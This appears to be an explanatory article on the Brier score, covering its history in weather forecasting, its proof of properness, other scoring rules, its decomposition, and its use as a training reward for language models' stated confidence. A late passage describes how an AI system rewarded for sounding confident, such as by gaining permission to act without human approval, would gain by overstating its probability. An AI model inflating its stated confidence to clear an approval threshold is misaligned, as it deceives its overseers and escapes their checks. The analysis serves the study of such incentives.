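# The Brier score: its origin, its properties, and its use as a training reward for predicted probabilities

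## Probability forecasts and the score Brier proposed in 1950

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Glenn W. Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950 for forecasts of rain. Weather services adopted it, followed later by forecasting tournaments. Since 2024, researchers have also used the formula to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to state how likely an answer is to be right or an event is to happen.

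A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1, instead of a plain yes or no. Even a familiar forecast such as "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" needs a definition before anyone can check it. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, give the official American definition: the chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at a point, averaged over the points of the forecast area. In practice, one official raingage determines whether it rained. When they surveyed almost 700 government forecasters, only 40.1% preferred that definition, while 35.6% preferred to state the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Gill (2008), in *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty for Service Providers*, cites research in which most New Yorkers, who had long experience of such forecasts, correctly took 30% to mean a three-in-ten chance. In four European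 cities without such forecasts, most people thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

Even when the event is clearly defined, a single outcome can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Ebert (2007), in *Verification of Probability Forecasts*, asked in a workshop quiz whether a forecast of an 80% chance of rain was good if it then rained. The right answer is "Don't know", which was one of the options. We expect rain after an 80% forecast, but it should also rain occasionally after a 10% forecast. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists connected with the World Meteorological Organization, therefore recommends checking a whole set of probability forecasts against what happened.

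The simplest such check is to collect all the occasions on which a forecaster said 80% and count how often it rained. If it rained on about 80% of them, and the same holds for the forecaster's other numbers, the forecaster is well calibrated. Stallard did this count in *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* for the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office, where the staff forecast the probability of rain four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965. For periods 12 to 24 hours ahead, they said 80% on 35 occasions and it rained on 28 of them, exactly 80%. They said 60% on 61 occasions and it rained on 37. The agreement was looser for periods 36 to 48 hours ahead, where they said 50% on 16 occasions and it rained on five. Sixteen cases are weak evidence, though, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer wet periods about one time in ten. Stallard also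 noted that a forecaster who stated the long-run average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated but of very little use.

### Playing the system

In 1906, decades before Brier's proposal, W. E. Cooke suggested rating the certainty of weather forecasts on a five-point scale, which Gill reprints. A 5 meant almost absolute certainty, a 4 meant that the forecaster might be wrong about once in ten times, and a 3 meant that he would probably be wrong about four times in ten. Cooke described 2 and 1 only in words, as "just possible" and "the barest possibility". Meteorologists long thought Cooke's work was the earliest of its kind, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reported that older writing on the subject had since been found. By 1920 the Weather Bureau office at Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical chances of rain for the Pecos Valley, a practice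 Cleve Hallenbeck described that year in an article on forecasting precipitation "in percentages of probability".

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) cites both men, along with Brier's own 1944 research paper on verifying a forecaster's confidence. Brier therefore treated the usefulness of probabilities as already argued. His three-page paper is about how to judge them, and it opens with a complaint about how meteorologists judged forecasts in general.

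Brier wrote that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, and that one of the strongest objections to it was that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful. A forecaster who knew the scoring system could ignore it, or he could choose his forecasts to improve his score, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". Hedging was tempting because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather.

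The Joint Working Group's guide gives figures that show how easily a forecaster can score well without skill. In its made-up year of yes-or-no forecasts, it rains on 105 days out of 365. The forecaster says "rain" on 82 of those 105 days, so the hit rate, the share of rainy days forecast correctly, is 78%. Saying "rain" every day would raise it to 100%. If the score is instead the share of all forecasts that came true, the forecaster gets 83%, and someone who says "no rain" every day gets 71%. In a drier place with ten wet days a year, saying "no rain" every day would score 97%.

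Brier wrote that a verification scheme "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He conceded that this is difficult, if not impossible, to achieve in general, and that some schemes are much worse than others. But he claimed that it appears possible in one situation, when the forecasts are probabilities.

### The formula and ten forecasts of rain

Suppose there are n occasions, and on each of them exactly one of r classes of event must occur. The classes might be rain and no rain, or cold, normal and warm. On occasion i the forecaster gives class j the probability fᵢⱼ, and the probabilities for one occasion add up to 1. Let Eᵢⱼ be 1 if class j occurred on that occasion and 0 if it did not. Brier's score is

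P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

Each class on each occasion is coded 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the stated probabilities, divided by the number of occasions. A forecaster who always gave 100% to the class that occurred would score 0. One who always gave 100% to a class that did not occur would score 2, because each occasion adds a squared error of 1 for the class given 100% and another 1 for the class that occurred, which was given 0%.

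A forecast of 70% for rain implies 30% for no rain. If it rains, the forecast's contribution to the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it stays dry, the contribution is (0.7 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98.

Brier applied the formula to ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster's score was 0.19. That score means little without a comparison, so Brier considered what someone who could not tell one occasion from another could have scored. If this person had forecast a 30% chance of rain every time, each of the three wet occasions would have contributed 0.98 and each of the seven dry ones 0.18, for an average of 0.42. If he had relied on a long-run average of, say, 20%, the contributions would have been 1.28 and 0.08, for an average of 0.44. The first three rows of the table below are Brier's figures, and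 the other three follow from his formula.

| Forecast on the ten occasions | Score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's own probabilities | 0.19 |
| 30% chance of rain every time | 0.42 |
| 20% chance of rain every time | 0.44 |
| 50% chance of rain every time | 0.50 |
| Certain of no rain every time | 0.60 |
| Certain of rain every time | 1.40 |

Brier identified two ways a forecaster can earn credit in these scores. A forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart, but recognises that the period as a whole will be wetter than usual, improves the score from 0.44 to 0.42. One who can tell them apart improves it much more, from 0.42 to 0.19. The fifth row is relevant to the complaint about hedging. Always forecasting "no rain" is right on seven occasions out of ten, yet it scores worse than admitting complete ignorance by forecasting 50% every time. Ten forecasts are only an illustration,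 and nobody could have known the 30% in the second row until the period was over.

### What Brier showed and what he asserted

The firm mathematical result in the paper concerns constant forecasts. If a forecaster must state the same probabilities on every occasion, the best ones to state are the frequencies with which the classes in fact occurred, and the lowest score he can reach is 1 minus the sum of the squares of those frequencies. For the ten occasions that is 1 − (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.42. Brier called this easy to show and left out the steps. McNulty (1988), in *A New Measure of Forecast Skill Using the Brier Score*, wrote them out for rain. Let b be the base rate, the share of occasions on which it rained, and let q be the constant forecast. Counting only the error on rain, the average squared error is

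b(q − 1)² + (1 − b)q² = b − 2bq + q²

The slope of this expression in q is 2q − 2b, which is zero when q = b. The error there reaches its minimum of b(1 − b). With b = 0.3 the minimum is 0.21, and adding the equal error on "no rain" gives Brier's 0.42.

Brier also claimed that when a forecaster cannot be sure, the score encourages him to state unbiased estimates of the probability of each event, which is the property Brier had asked for at the start. He wrote that a forecaster who thinks he can beat the system by putting down only zeros and ones, when his skill does not justify them, "is fooling nobody but himself". The claim is true, and a general proof takes only a few lines, but Brier did not print one. He said instead that a little experience with the score would soon convince people. The result on constant forecasts does not establish the claim, because it compares one number, repeated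 over a finished record, with frequencies that are known only afterwards. The claim is about the probability that the forecaster himself believes on a single occasion, before the outcome is known.

Brier looked at calibration separately by grouping 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group with how often it had rained. The stated probabilities were related to the observed frequencies, though he thought the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that even good agreement would not show how useful the forecasts were, because usefulness also depends on how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

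Brier ends the paper by reporting that a Weather Bureau section working on short-range forecasting had been scoring its experimental six-hour rain forecasts this way for several months. Some of the staff had objected at first. Brier attributed most of the objections to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how seldom the forecasters could predict rain with any confidence. He acknowledged that a few questions about the method needed further study.

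### Two scales

Most weather offices use a modified version of Brier's formula. With only two classes, half of the sum is redundant, because if the stated chance of rain is too low by 0.3, the stated chance of no rain is too high by 0.3, and the two squared errors are equal. The US National Weather Service therefore counts only the squared error for the event, a change that McNulty credits to Frederick Sanders in 1963. If q is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, this version of the score is the average of (q − y)² and runs from 0 to 1. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 on this scale and 0.50 on the original one.

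Both versions go by the same name, so readers can mistakenly compare scores that are on different scales. McNulty lists scores from 0.038 to 0.117, on the 0-to-1 scale, for ten forecasters at Topeka, Kansas, in the cold season of 1987–88. The forecaster in Brier's paper scored 0.19, which is about 0.095 on that scale. He would rank tenth of the eleven, but a reader who missed the difference in scale would rank him last. Even the converted comparison is not quite fair to him, because it rained on 30% of his occasions and on under 12% of Topeka's, and the Joint Working Group notes that a good score takes less skill when the event is rare.

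For events with two classes, doubling or halving converts one scale to the other, but no fixed factor does so for three or more. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of a football match with three possible results, which Brazil wins. Forecaster C had given Brazil 50% and each of the other two results 25%. Forecaster D had given Brazil 55%, one other result 45% and the last one 0%. The paper adds up the squares over all three results, halves the sum by convention, and puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. C gets −0.19 and D gets −0.20, so C does slightly better. If only the probability of a Brazil win is scored, with (q − y)², C gets 0.25 and D gets about 0.20. Lower is better on this scale, so D does better. The order changes because the full sum also depends on how a forecaster divided the remaining probability among the results that did not happen, and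 D had put all of it on one result. A published Brier score is thus hard to interpret unless its author also states the number of classes, the scale and the sign.

### From weather offices to tournaments

Public probability forecasts spread slowly at first. According to Winkler and Murphy, a private company, the Travelers Weather Service, began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955, and the government's forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. The nationwide American programme began in 1965, against some initial resistance from forecasters and the public (Murphy and Winkler, 1973, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*). By the time Stallard reported on the Philadelphia trial, Brier's verification techniques had "come into general use", and in 1982 the National Weather Service wrote the 0-to-1 version of the score into its national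 verification plan. By 2004 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had a web page of Brier scores for its rain forecasts. The score was also used outside meteorology, in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. The organisers used Brier's original formula, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The Berkeley statistician David Aldous likewise notes that the score in such tournaments is twice the squared error, which puts it on the 0-to-2 scale.

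### A score as a reward

Brier worried that scores change what forecasters do, but this effect also makes scores useful for teaching. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes an online program, developed with the Open Philanthropy Project, in which people practise on thousands of questions, from trivia to simple sums. They see a score immediately after each prediction to help them improve the next one.

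*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) treats a forecasting website's score as a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number that someone then tries to maximise. Some sites rank people by a relative Brier score, which compares each person's score with everyone else's. A forecaster on such a site could open many puppet accounts and enter bad forecasts with them. This would worsen the crowd's average and raise her ranking without improving her own forecasts. The ranking therefore creates a bad incentive even though it uses Brier's formula unchanged.

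A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine the probabilities, and training changes these numbers. The first and longest stage of training makes the model better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of existing text.

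These token probabilities differ from the model's stated confidence, which is a probability it writes in its answer, as in "Canberra, and I am 80% sure". The stated confidence consists of tokens like the rest of the answer, and a model can write "80%" as easily when its answers are right half the time as when they are right 80% of the time.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can change the probability that the model writes. The model produces a response, a separate program gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make responses with higher rewards more probable. Repeating this over many prompts and responses raises the average reward. The person who designs the training chooses the reward, which may be as crude as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ignoring the stated probability.

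Brier's formula can serve as a training reward if its sign is reversed, because lower Brier scores are better and training maximizes reward. The reward is then −(q − y)², where q is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. "Canberra, 80%" earns −0.04 if Canberra is correct and −0.64 if it is not, while "Canberra, 100%" earns 0 or −1. Averaged over many questions, this reward is the negative of the Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale, so training that raises the reward lowers the score.

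## Why the score rewards honest probabilities

Training with this reward makes sense only if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier claimed that they do, but he did not prove it.

### The proof for yes-or-no events

Suppose that an event has probability p and the forecaster states q. With probability p the event happens and the squared error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the squared error is q². The expected score is the average of the two errors, weighted by their probabilities:

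p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²

Adding and subtracting p² turns the right-hand side into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. The other term is a square, so it is zero when q = p and positive for every other q. Stating p therefore gives a lower expected score than any other report. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. A rule is proper but not strictly proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but some other report can match it.

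McNulty's calculation for constant forecasts led to the same expression, with the base rate b in place of the forecaster's belief p. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, warn that calling this belief the "true probability" can mislead, because two forecasters may hold different beliefs about the same event. The algebra is the same whether p is the real chance or only the forecaster's opinion, so the forecaster should state p in either case.

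The table gives the expected scores for an event with p = 0.7. The last column uses the absolute error, which is the unsquared gap between q and y.

| Stated probability q | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected absolute error is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. If the score used absolute error instead of squared error, a forecaster who believes 70% would therefore do best by reporting 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the best report is either 0% or 100% for every belief except exactly 50%, where all reports have the same expected error.

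The squared error has its own weakness, which is that it barely penalizes small departures from the honest probability. Honesty always gives the lowest expected penalty, but being off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to it, and being off by one point adds only 0.0001.

In 1967 the meteorologists Murphy and Epstein gave Brier's word "hedging" an exact meaning, which is stating a probability other than the one you believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson derive a test for whether a score leaves room for it. Let S₁(q) be the penalty if the event happens and S₀(q) the penalty if it does not. The honest report can minimise the expected penalty only if the slope of that penalty is zero at q = p, and this requires

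S₀′(q) / S₁′(q) = −q / (1 − q)

For the squared error, the two slopes are 2q and −2(1 − q), which have the required ratio. For the absolute error, they are 1 and −1, so the ratio is always −1, which is correct only when q is 50%. Some meteorologists wanted a score to be "equitable", meaning that all constant forecasts get the same expected score because they are all equally unskilled. That would require a ratio that does not change with q, so no proper score that averages separate penalties for each forecast can be equitable.

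### Several classes, and probabilities that do not add up

Brier's original formula sums over all the classes that might occur, and the proof extends to it one class at a time. Class j either occurs or does not, so its expected squared error is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + (fⱼ − pⱼ)², where fⱼ is the stated probability. Adding these up over the classes, whose probabilities pⱼ sum to 1, gives

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ² + Σⱼ (fⱼ − pⱼ)²

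Only the last sum depends on the stated probabilities, and it is zero only when they all equal the believed ones. For example, a forecaster who believes that the chances of cold, normal and warm weather are 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected score of 0.62 on Brier's original scale if they state those probabilities. Stating 60%, 30% and 10% instead adds 0.01 for each of the two altered classes, which raises the expected score to 0.64.

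Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who held that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, used the squared penalty to argue that such beliefs must obey the laws of probability. If someone states 60% for rain and 60% for no rain, the total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Stating 50% for each would give a penalty of 0.50 in either case. De Finetti proved that whenever a set of stated probabilities breaks the laws, another set has a lower total squared penalty in every possible outcome, so we can tell that the first set is a mistake without knowing the true chances.

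### One convex curve behind every proper rule

The squared error is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all have the same geometry. To see it, take the score in its reward form, −(q − y)². Stating q then amounts to choosing a pair of payments, −(1 − q)² if the event happens and −q² if it does not. The expected value of such a pair is a straight line when plotted against p:

(2q − 1)p − q²

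An honest forecaster's expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the event's probability. Plotted against p, this curve is zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. It is strictly convex, meaning it bends upwards everywhere, so each tangent line touches it at one point and lies below it elsewhere. The expected reward for reporting q is a straight line, the tangent at p = q. For a report of 90%, the line is 0.8p − 0.81, and it meets the curve at p = 0.9, where both equal −0.09. If the event's probability is 0.7, the line gives −0.25 and the curve −0.21. Reporting 90% instead of 70% therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.04, which equals (0.9 − 0.7)².

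Any other strictly convex curve G would do as well. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the recipe for yes-or-no events. Pay the forecaster G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not, where G′ is the slope of the curve. The expected reward for stating q is then the tangent to G at q, so honesty is the only way to reach the curve. The cost of stating q when the probability is p is the gap between curve and tangent:

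G(p) − G(q) − G′(q)(p − q)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. Like a distance, it is zero only when the two probabilities agree, but it can change when they are swapped. For the Brier score, it is the squared distance between them.

The recipe also produces every strictly proper rule. Under any such rule, each report's average score is a straight line when plotted against p, and at each p the honest report is on the highest line. The upper edge of a collection of straight lines is always convex. It is strictly convex if honesty is always the unique best report, because a straight stretch in the edge would mean that one report was best for a whole range of beliefs. A count of correct yes-or-no forecasts, which gives 1 point if the class rated likelier occurs and 0 otherwise, has such straight stretches. It is proper but not strictly proper, because at p = 0.7, stating 51%,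 70% or 99% earns 0.7 on average.

Several people developed this theory over half a century. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1952 that another rule, the log score, is strictly proper. In the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border finds Brier's own argument hard to follow and credits John McCarthy with stating the general theorem in 1956, without a proof. The statistician L. J. Savage treated the theory more fully in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery name the result for a finite number of classes after McCarthy and Savage. Hendrickson and Buehler used convex analysis to extend it to continuous quantities in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (1971). According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterisation for general outcomes in work published in 2007.

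In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had started by asking how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals the probabilities he actually believes. The mathematician Gleason had found an error in McCarthy's paper affecting the case with only two possible weathers. McCarthy wrote that by then he "had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue".

McCarthy also wanted to pay the weatherman for finding things out, and a convex expected reward does this too. Under Brier's rule, a forecaster who believes 50% expects a reward of −0.25. Suppose a test will move the belief to 20% or 80%, with equal chances. The expected reward is −0.16 in either case, so the test raises the forecaster's expected reward by 0.09. McCarthy wanted the weatherman to run exactly the tests that his employer would have run at the same cost. The solution, he wrote, amounts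 to selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair bet on the weather, so that the weatherman earns whatever decisions based on his forecast earn.

### The score as an average over decisions

Brier's score can be interpreted in the same way, with many small businesses instead of one. For example, a fruit grower can cover her trees against frost. The covers cost a fraction t of the crop's value and save the whole crop if frost comes. Compared with doing nothing, covering the trees gains her y − t, as a fraction of the crop's value, where y is 1 if frost comes and 0 otherwise. Her average gain is p − t, where p is the chance of frost, so she should cover the trees when p exceeds t. She does not know p, so she relies on the forecast probability q and covers the trees when q exceeds t.

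Now suppose there are many growers, whose thresholds t are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with thresholds below q act and the rest do nothing. Their average gain is

∫₀^q (y − t) dt = qy − q²/2

Doubling it gives 2qy − q². Since y is either 0 or 1, y² = y, and the doubled gain can also be written as

y − (q − y)²

This is the negative squared error plus y. A weather forecaster cannot change y, so adding it does not change the best report. The forecaster who minimises the Brier score therefore maximises the total gain of an evenly spread population of users. The added y does matter for a language model that also chooses the answer whose correctness it is predicting, because that choice affects y.

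The same picture shows why a false report worsens the expected score by the square of the error. If the chance of frost is 70% and the forecaster says 90%, growers with thresholds below 70% or above 90% still make the right choice. Only the 20% of growers in between are misled. A misled grower with threshold t loses t − 0.7 in expectation, which averages 0.1 across the group. The loss over the whole population is therefore 0.02, or 0.04 after doubling, which is the square of the 0.2 error. An error twice as large misleads twice as many growers and doubles their average loss, so the total loss is four times as large.

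*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models that answer questions. Acting here means giving an answer instead of saying "I don't know", and t is the minimum confidence at which a user wants an answer. For each t, the model gets 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Averaging over evenly spread values of t gives 2qy − q² again, where q is the model's stated confidence.

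This derivation depends on the even spread, which assumes that as many users have thresholds between 0% and 1% as between 50% and 51%, and that their decisions matter equally. That may be a tolerable guess for everyday rain, but it is a poor one for a dam failure, where the people downstream may want to leave at a chance of one in a thousand. If the chance is 1% and the forecaster says 0%, the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001, because almost none of the imagined users have thresholds that low. If all the real users do, the forecast misleads many or all of them, yet the score barely changes.

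In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events is an average of this kind with its own weighting of the thresholds, so the choice of rule determines how much the decisions made at each threshold count. A rule is strictly proper if it gives some weight to every interval of thresholds, however short. When the curve G is smooth, the weight at each threshold is how sharply G bends there. For Brier's score that weight is 2 everywhere, which is where the doubling came from.

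### The log and spherical scores

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is ln q if the event occurs and ln(1 − q) if it does not. Its weight at threshold t is 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues obtain a version of the log score by averaging their answering reward with these weights, which they have to cut off slightly short of 0 and 1 to keep the total finite.

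The spherical score divides the probability stated for what happened by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities. For a yes-or-no event that happens, a stated probability of q earns a reward of q/√(q² + (1 − q)²). The score's weight, which comes from how its curve bends, is about 2.8 times as large at 50% as at 0% or 100%. Compared with Brier's even weighting, the spherical score therefore gives more weight to users with thresholds near 50%, and the log score gives more weight to those who act on very small chances or need near-certainty.

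The three rules produce raw scores on different scales. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) rescales them so that all three give the same score to a forecaster who is certain and right, and the same score to one who admits ignorance. The table shows the rescaled scores for a yes-or-no event, where being certain and right scores 1, a 50% forecast scores 0, and higher is better.

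| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Spherical | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −2.24 | −2.04 | −2.32 |
| 1% | −2.92 | −2.38 | −5.64 |
| 0.1% | −2.99 | −2.41 | −8.97 |
| 0% | −3 | −2.41 | minus infinity |

The rules differ only mildly when a forecaster gave the event that happened a probability of about 10% or more. Below that, the Brier and spherical scores level off while the log score keeps falling. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% scores barely worse under the Brier rule than one who gave it 1%, although the second thought it ten times as likely. Under the log rule, the first forecaster scores 3.3 points lower than the second.

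The Brier and log scores also differ in how much a false report adds to the expected penalty. Stating 0.1% when the chance is 1% and stating 49.1% when the chance is 50% are both errors of 0.9 percentage points. Both add the same amount under Brier's rule, but under the log score the error near zero adds about 87 times as much as the other.

The oldest theoretical argument for the log score concerns events with three or more classes. Bickel reports that Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved in 1966 that, for such events, the log score is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. They assumed that the score varies smoothly with that probability, but McCutcheon shows in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* that the assumption is unnecessary. Other proper rules also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the classes that did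 not occur, which is why the forecaster who gave Brazil 55% could score worse than the one who gave it 50%. Bickel observes that students would probably find such a result unfair in an exam. The log score is also the only proper rule for which the difference between two forecasters' total scores directly measures how far the evidence favours one over the other, in line with Bayes' rule for updating beliefs.

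Gneiting and Raftery reply that it is debatable whether a score should depend only on the probability given to the true outcome. Atmospheric scientists often want to give credit for near misses, so that a forecast centred on 21 degrees scores better than one centred on 35 when the temperature is 20. This is a fair objection to the principle, but it does not favour Brier's score, which also gives no credit for near misses. For yes-or-no events, the principle rules out no scoring rule, because every rule depends only on q and y.

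A better argument for Brier's score is its symmetry. Savage showed that for two classes it is the only proper rule, apart from changes of scale, under which stating 10% when the true probability is 20% worsens the expected score as much as stating 20% when the true probability is 10%. The economist Reinhard Selten extended the result to any number of classes in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), which derives the rule from four desirable properties, including this symmetry. Selten was comparing rival theories of how people behave in experiments, where nobody knows in advance which theory is right, and an asymmetric penalty would treat the two possible mistakes differently. A safety engineer, though, may want an asymmetric penalty, since understating a small risk can be far worse than overstating it.

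A more practical difference is that the Brier score is bounded and the log score is not. If an event happens that a forecaster had given 0%, the forecaster's average log score becomes infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts were. The usual remedy is to treat any report below some small number, say 0.1%, as that number. This keeps the score finite, but all reports below the limit then earn the same score, so the forecaster has no reason to distinguish among them.

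How much the choice of rule matters also depends on the forecasts. Bickel compared the three rules on the answers of 1,030 Stanford students, who over five years had assigned probabilities to the four options of each multiple-choice question in an exam. The students' whole-exam rankings under Brier's rule and the log score had a correlation of 0.991. In an earlier experiment with stock prices, in which 72 people divided their probability among five classes, the correlation was only 0.864. The students knew that the log score would determine their marks, so they had reason to avoid very small probabilities, where the rules disagree most. The theory doesn't settle whether to use the log score, which is more sensitive to extreme probabilities, or Brier's rule, which limits the penalty for any single miss. Training experiments can test which works better in practice.

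### When honesty stops paying

A proper score gives a reason for honesty only to a forecaster whose sole aim is the best expected score. People paid for their scores may also care about risk. Bickel explains that under a proper rule, a risk-averse forecaster does better by moving the report towards 50%, which makes the payment less variable, and a risk-seeking one by moving it towards 0% or 100%. In one 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler, a risk-averse forecaster who believes 90% should state about 64%. Bickel finds much smaller shifts in many other cases, with the smallest usually under the log score. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston treat the expert as maximising the expected utility of the payment, meaning its value to the person who gets it. An organiser who knows that utility can transform the payments to cancel its effect, but organisers seldom know it.

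A prize for first place distorts reports of what people believe even more, and does so even if the contestants are indifferent to risk. Suppose twenty people forecast one event, all believe its probability is 70%, and the best Brier score wins, with ties broken at random. If everyone is honest, each has a 5% chance of the prize. A contestant who reports 71% instead beats all the others whenever the event happens, which raises her chance to 70% and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0001. The others can respond with 72%, and the reports can keep rising to 100%. But once nineteen people report 100%, the last one does best to report something lower. She then wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which gives her a 30% chance instead of the 5% she would get by joining the tie.

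Adding more questions weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With ten independent events of this kind, a contestant who says 100% every time has a much worse expected score than her nineteen honest rivals. She still beats them all if at least nine of the events happen, and the chance of that is about 15%, three times her chance of winning if she were honest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Witkowski and others from 2023 that found the same distortion in forecasting competitions, where a winner-take-all prize pushes forecasts towards the extremes. Paying each contestant according to her own score would avoid this distortion.

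Lovén and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that gain something from sounding confident, such as permission to act without human approval. Any such benefit adds to the reward a term that depends on the reported probability q, which shifts the best report away from the believed probability p. With a bonus of aq, the forecaster maximises −(q − p)² + aq, which peaks at q = p + a/2. A bonus of just 0.1q raises the best report from an honest 70% to 75%. An approval threshold has a similar effect. If approval requires a stated confidence of 80% and adds 0.05 to the reward, a system that believes 70% gains by stating 80%, because the false report lowers its expected score by only 0.01.

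The proof also assumes that p is fixed before the forecaster gives a probability. An honest forecaster's expected score is p(1 − p), which is worst when p is 50% and perfect when p is 0% or 100%. A forecaster who can influence the event therefore has a reason to make it more predictable, either by causing it or by preventing it.

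## What one Brier score mixes together

A Brier score depends on the events as well as the forecaster, because even an honest forecaster's expected score varies with p. Almost anyone can score well by forecasting whether it will rain in a desert, while an honest forecaster of fair coin tosses always gets 0.25. The score also mixes how well the forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies with how well the forecaster tells likely cases from unlikely ones. Murphy separated these three influences in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which extended a two-term partition Sanders published in 1963.

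### Murphy's three terms

Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Group k contains nₖ of the n forecasts, all of them stating qₖ, and the event happened in a fraction bₖ of these cases. The forecast is constant within the group, so McNulty's formula for constant forecasts applies, and the group's average squared error is

bₖ(1 − bₖ) + (qₖ − bₖ)²

Sanders's version is the average of this expression over all the groups, weighted by their size. As Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, explains, Murphy then split the first part in two. If b is the base rate in the whole set, the weighted average of bₖ(1 − bₖ) equals b(1 − b) minus the weighted average of (bₖ − b)². The result is

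Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(qₖ − bₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(bₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero when every group's frequency matches its stated probability. The second is the resolution, which is large when the groups' frequencies are far from the base rate. It is subtracted, so more resolution means a better score. The last term, the uncertainty, depends only on the base rate and is largest, at 0.25, when the base rate is 50%. Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", even though lower values are better. Sanders used "resolution" for a different quantity, the average of bₖ(1 − bₖ), which a forecaster wants to keep small.

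Suppose a forecaster says 20% five times and the event happens once, and says 80% five times and it happens three times. The base rate is 4 in 10, and the three terms are:

- calibration error: ½(0.2 − 0.2)² + ½(0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.02
- resolution: ½(0.2 − 0.4)² + ½(0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04
- uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Averaging the squared errors directly gives the same answer. The 20% forecasts contribute one squared error of 0.64 and four of 0.04, which add up to 0.80. The 80% forecasts contribute three of 0.04 and two of 0.64, which add up to 1.40. The total for the ten forecasts is 2.20, or 0.22 per forecast.

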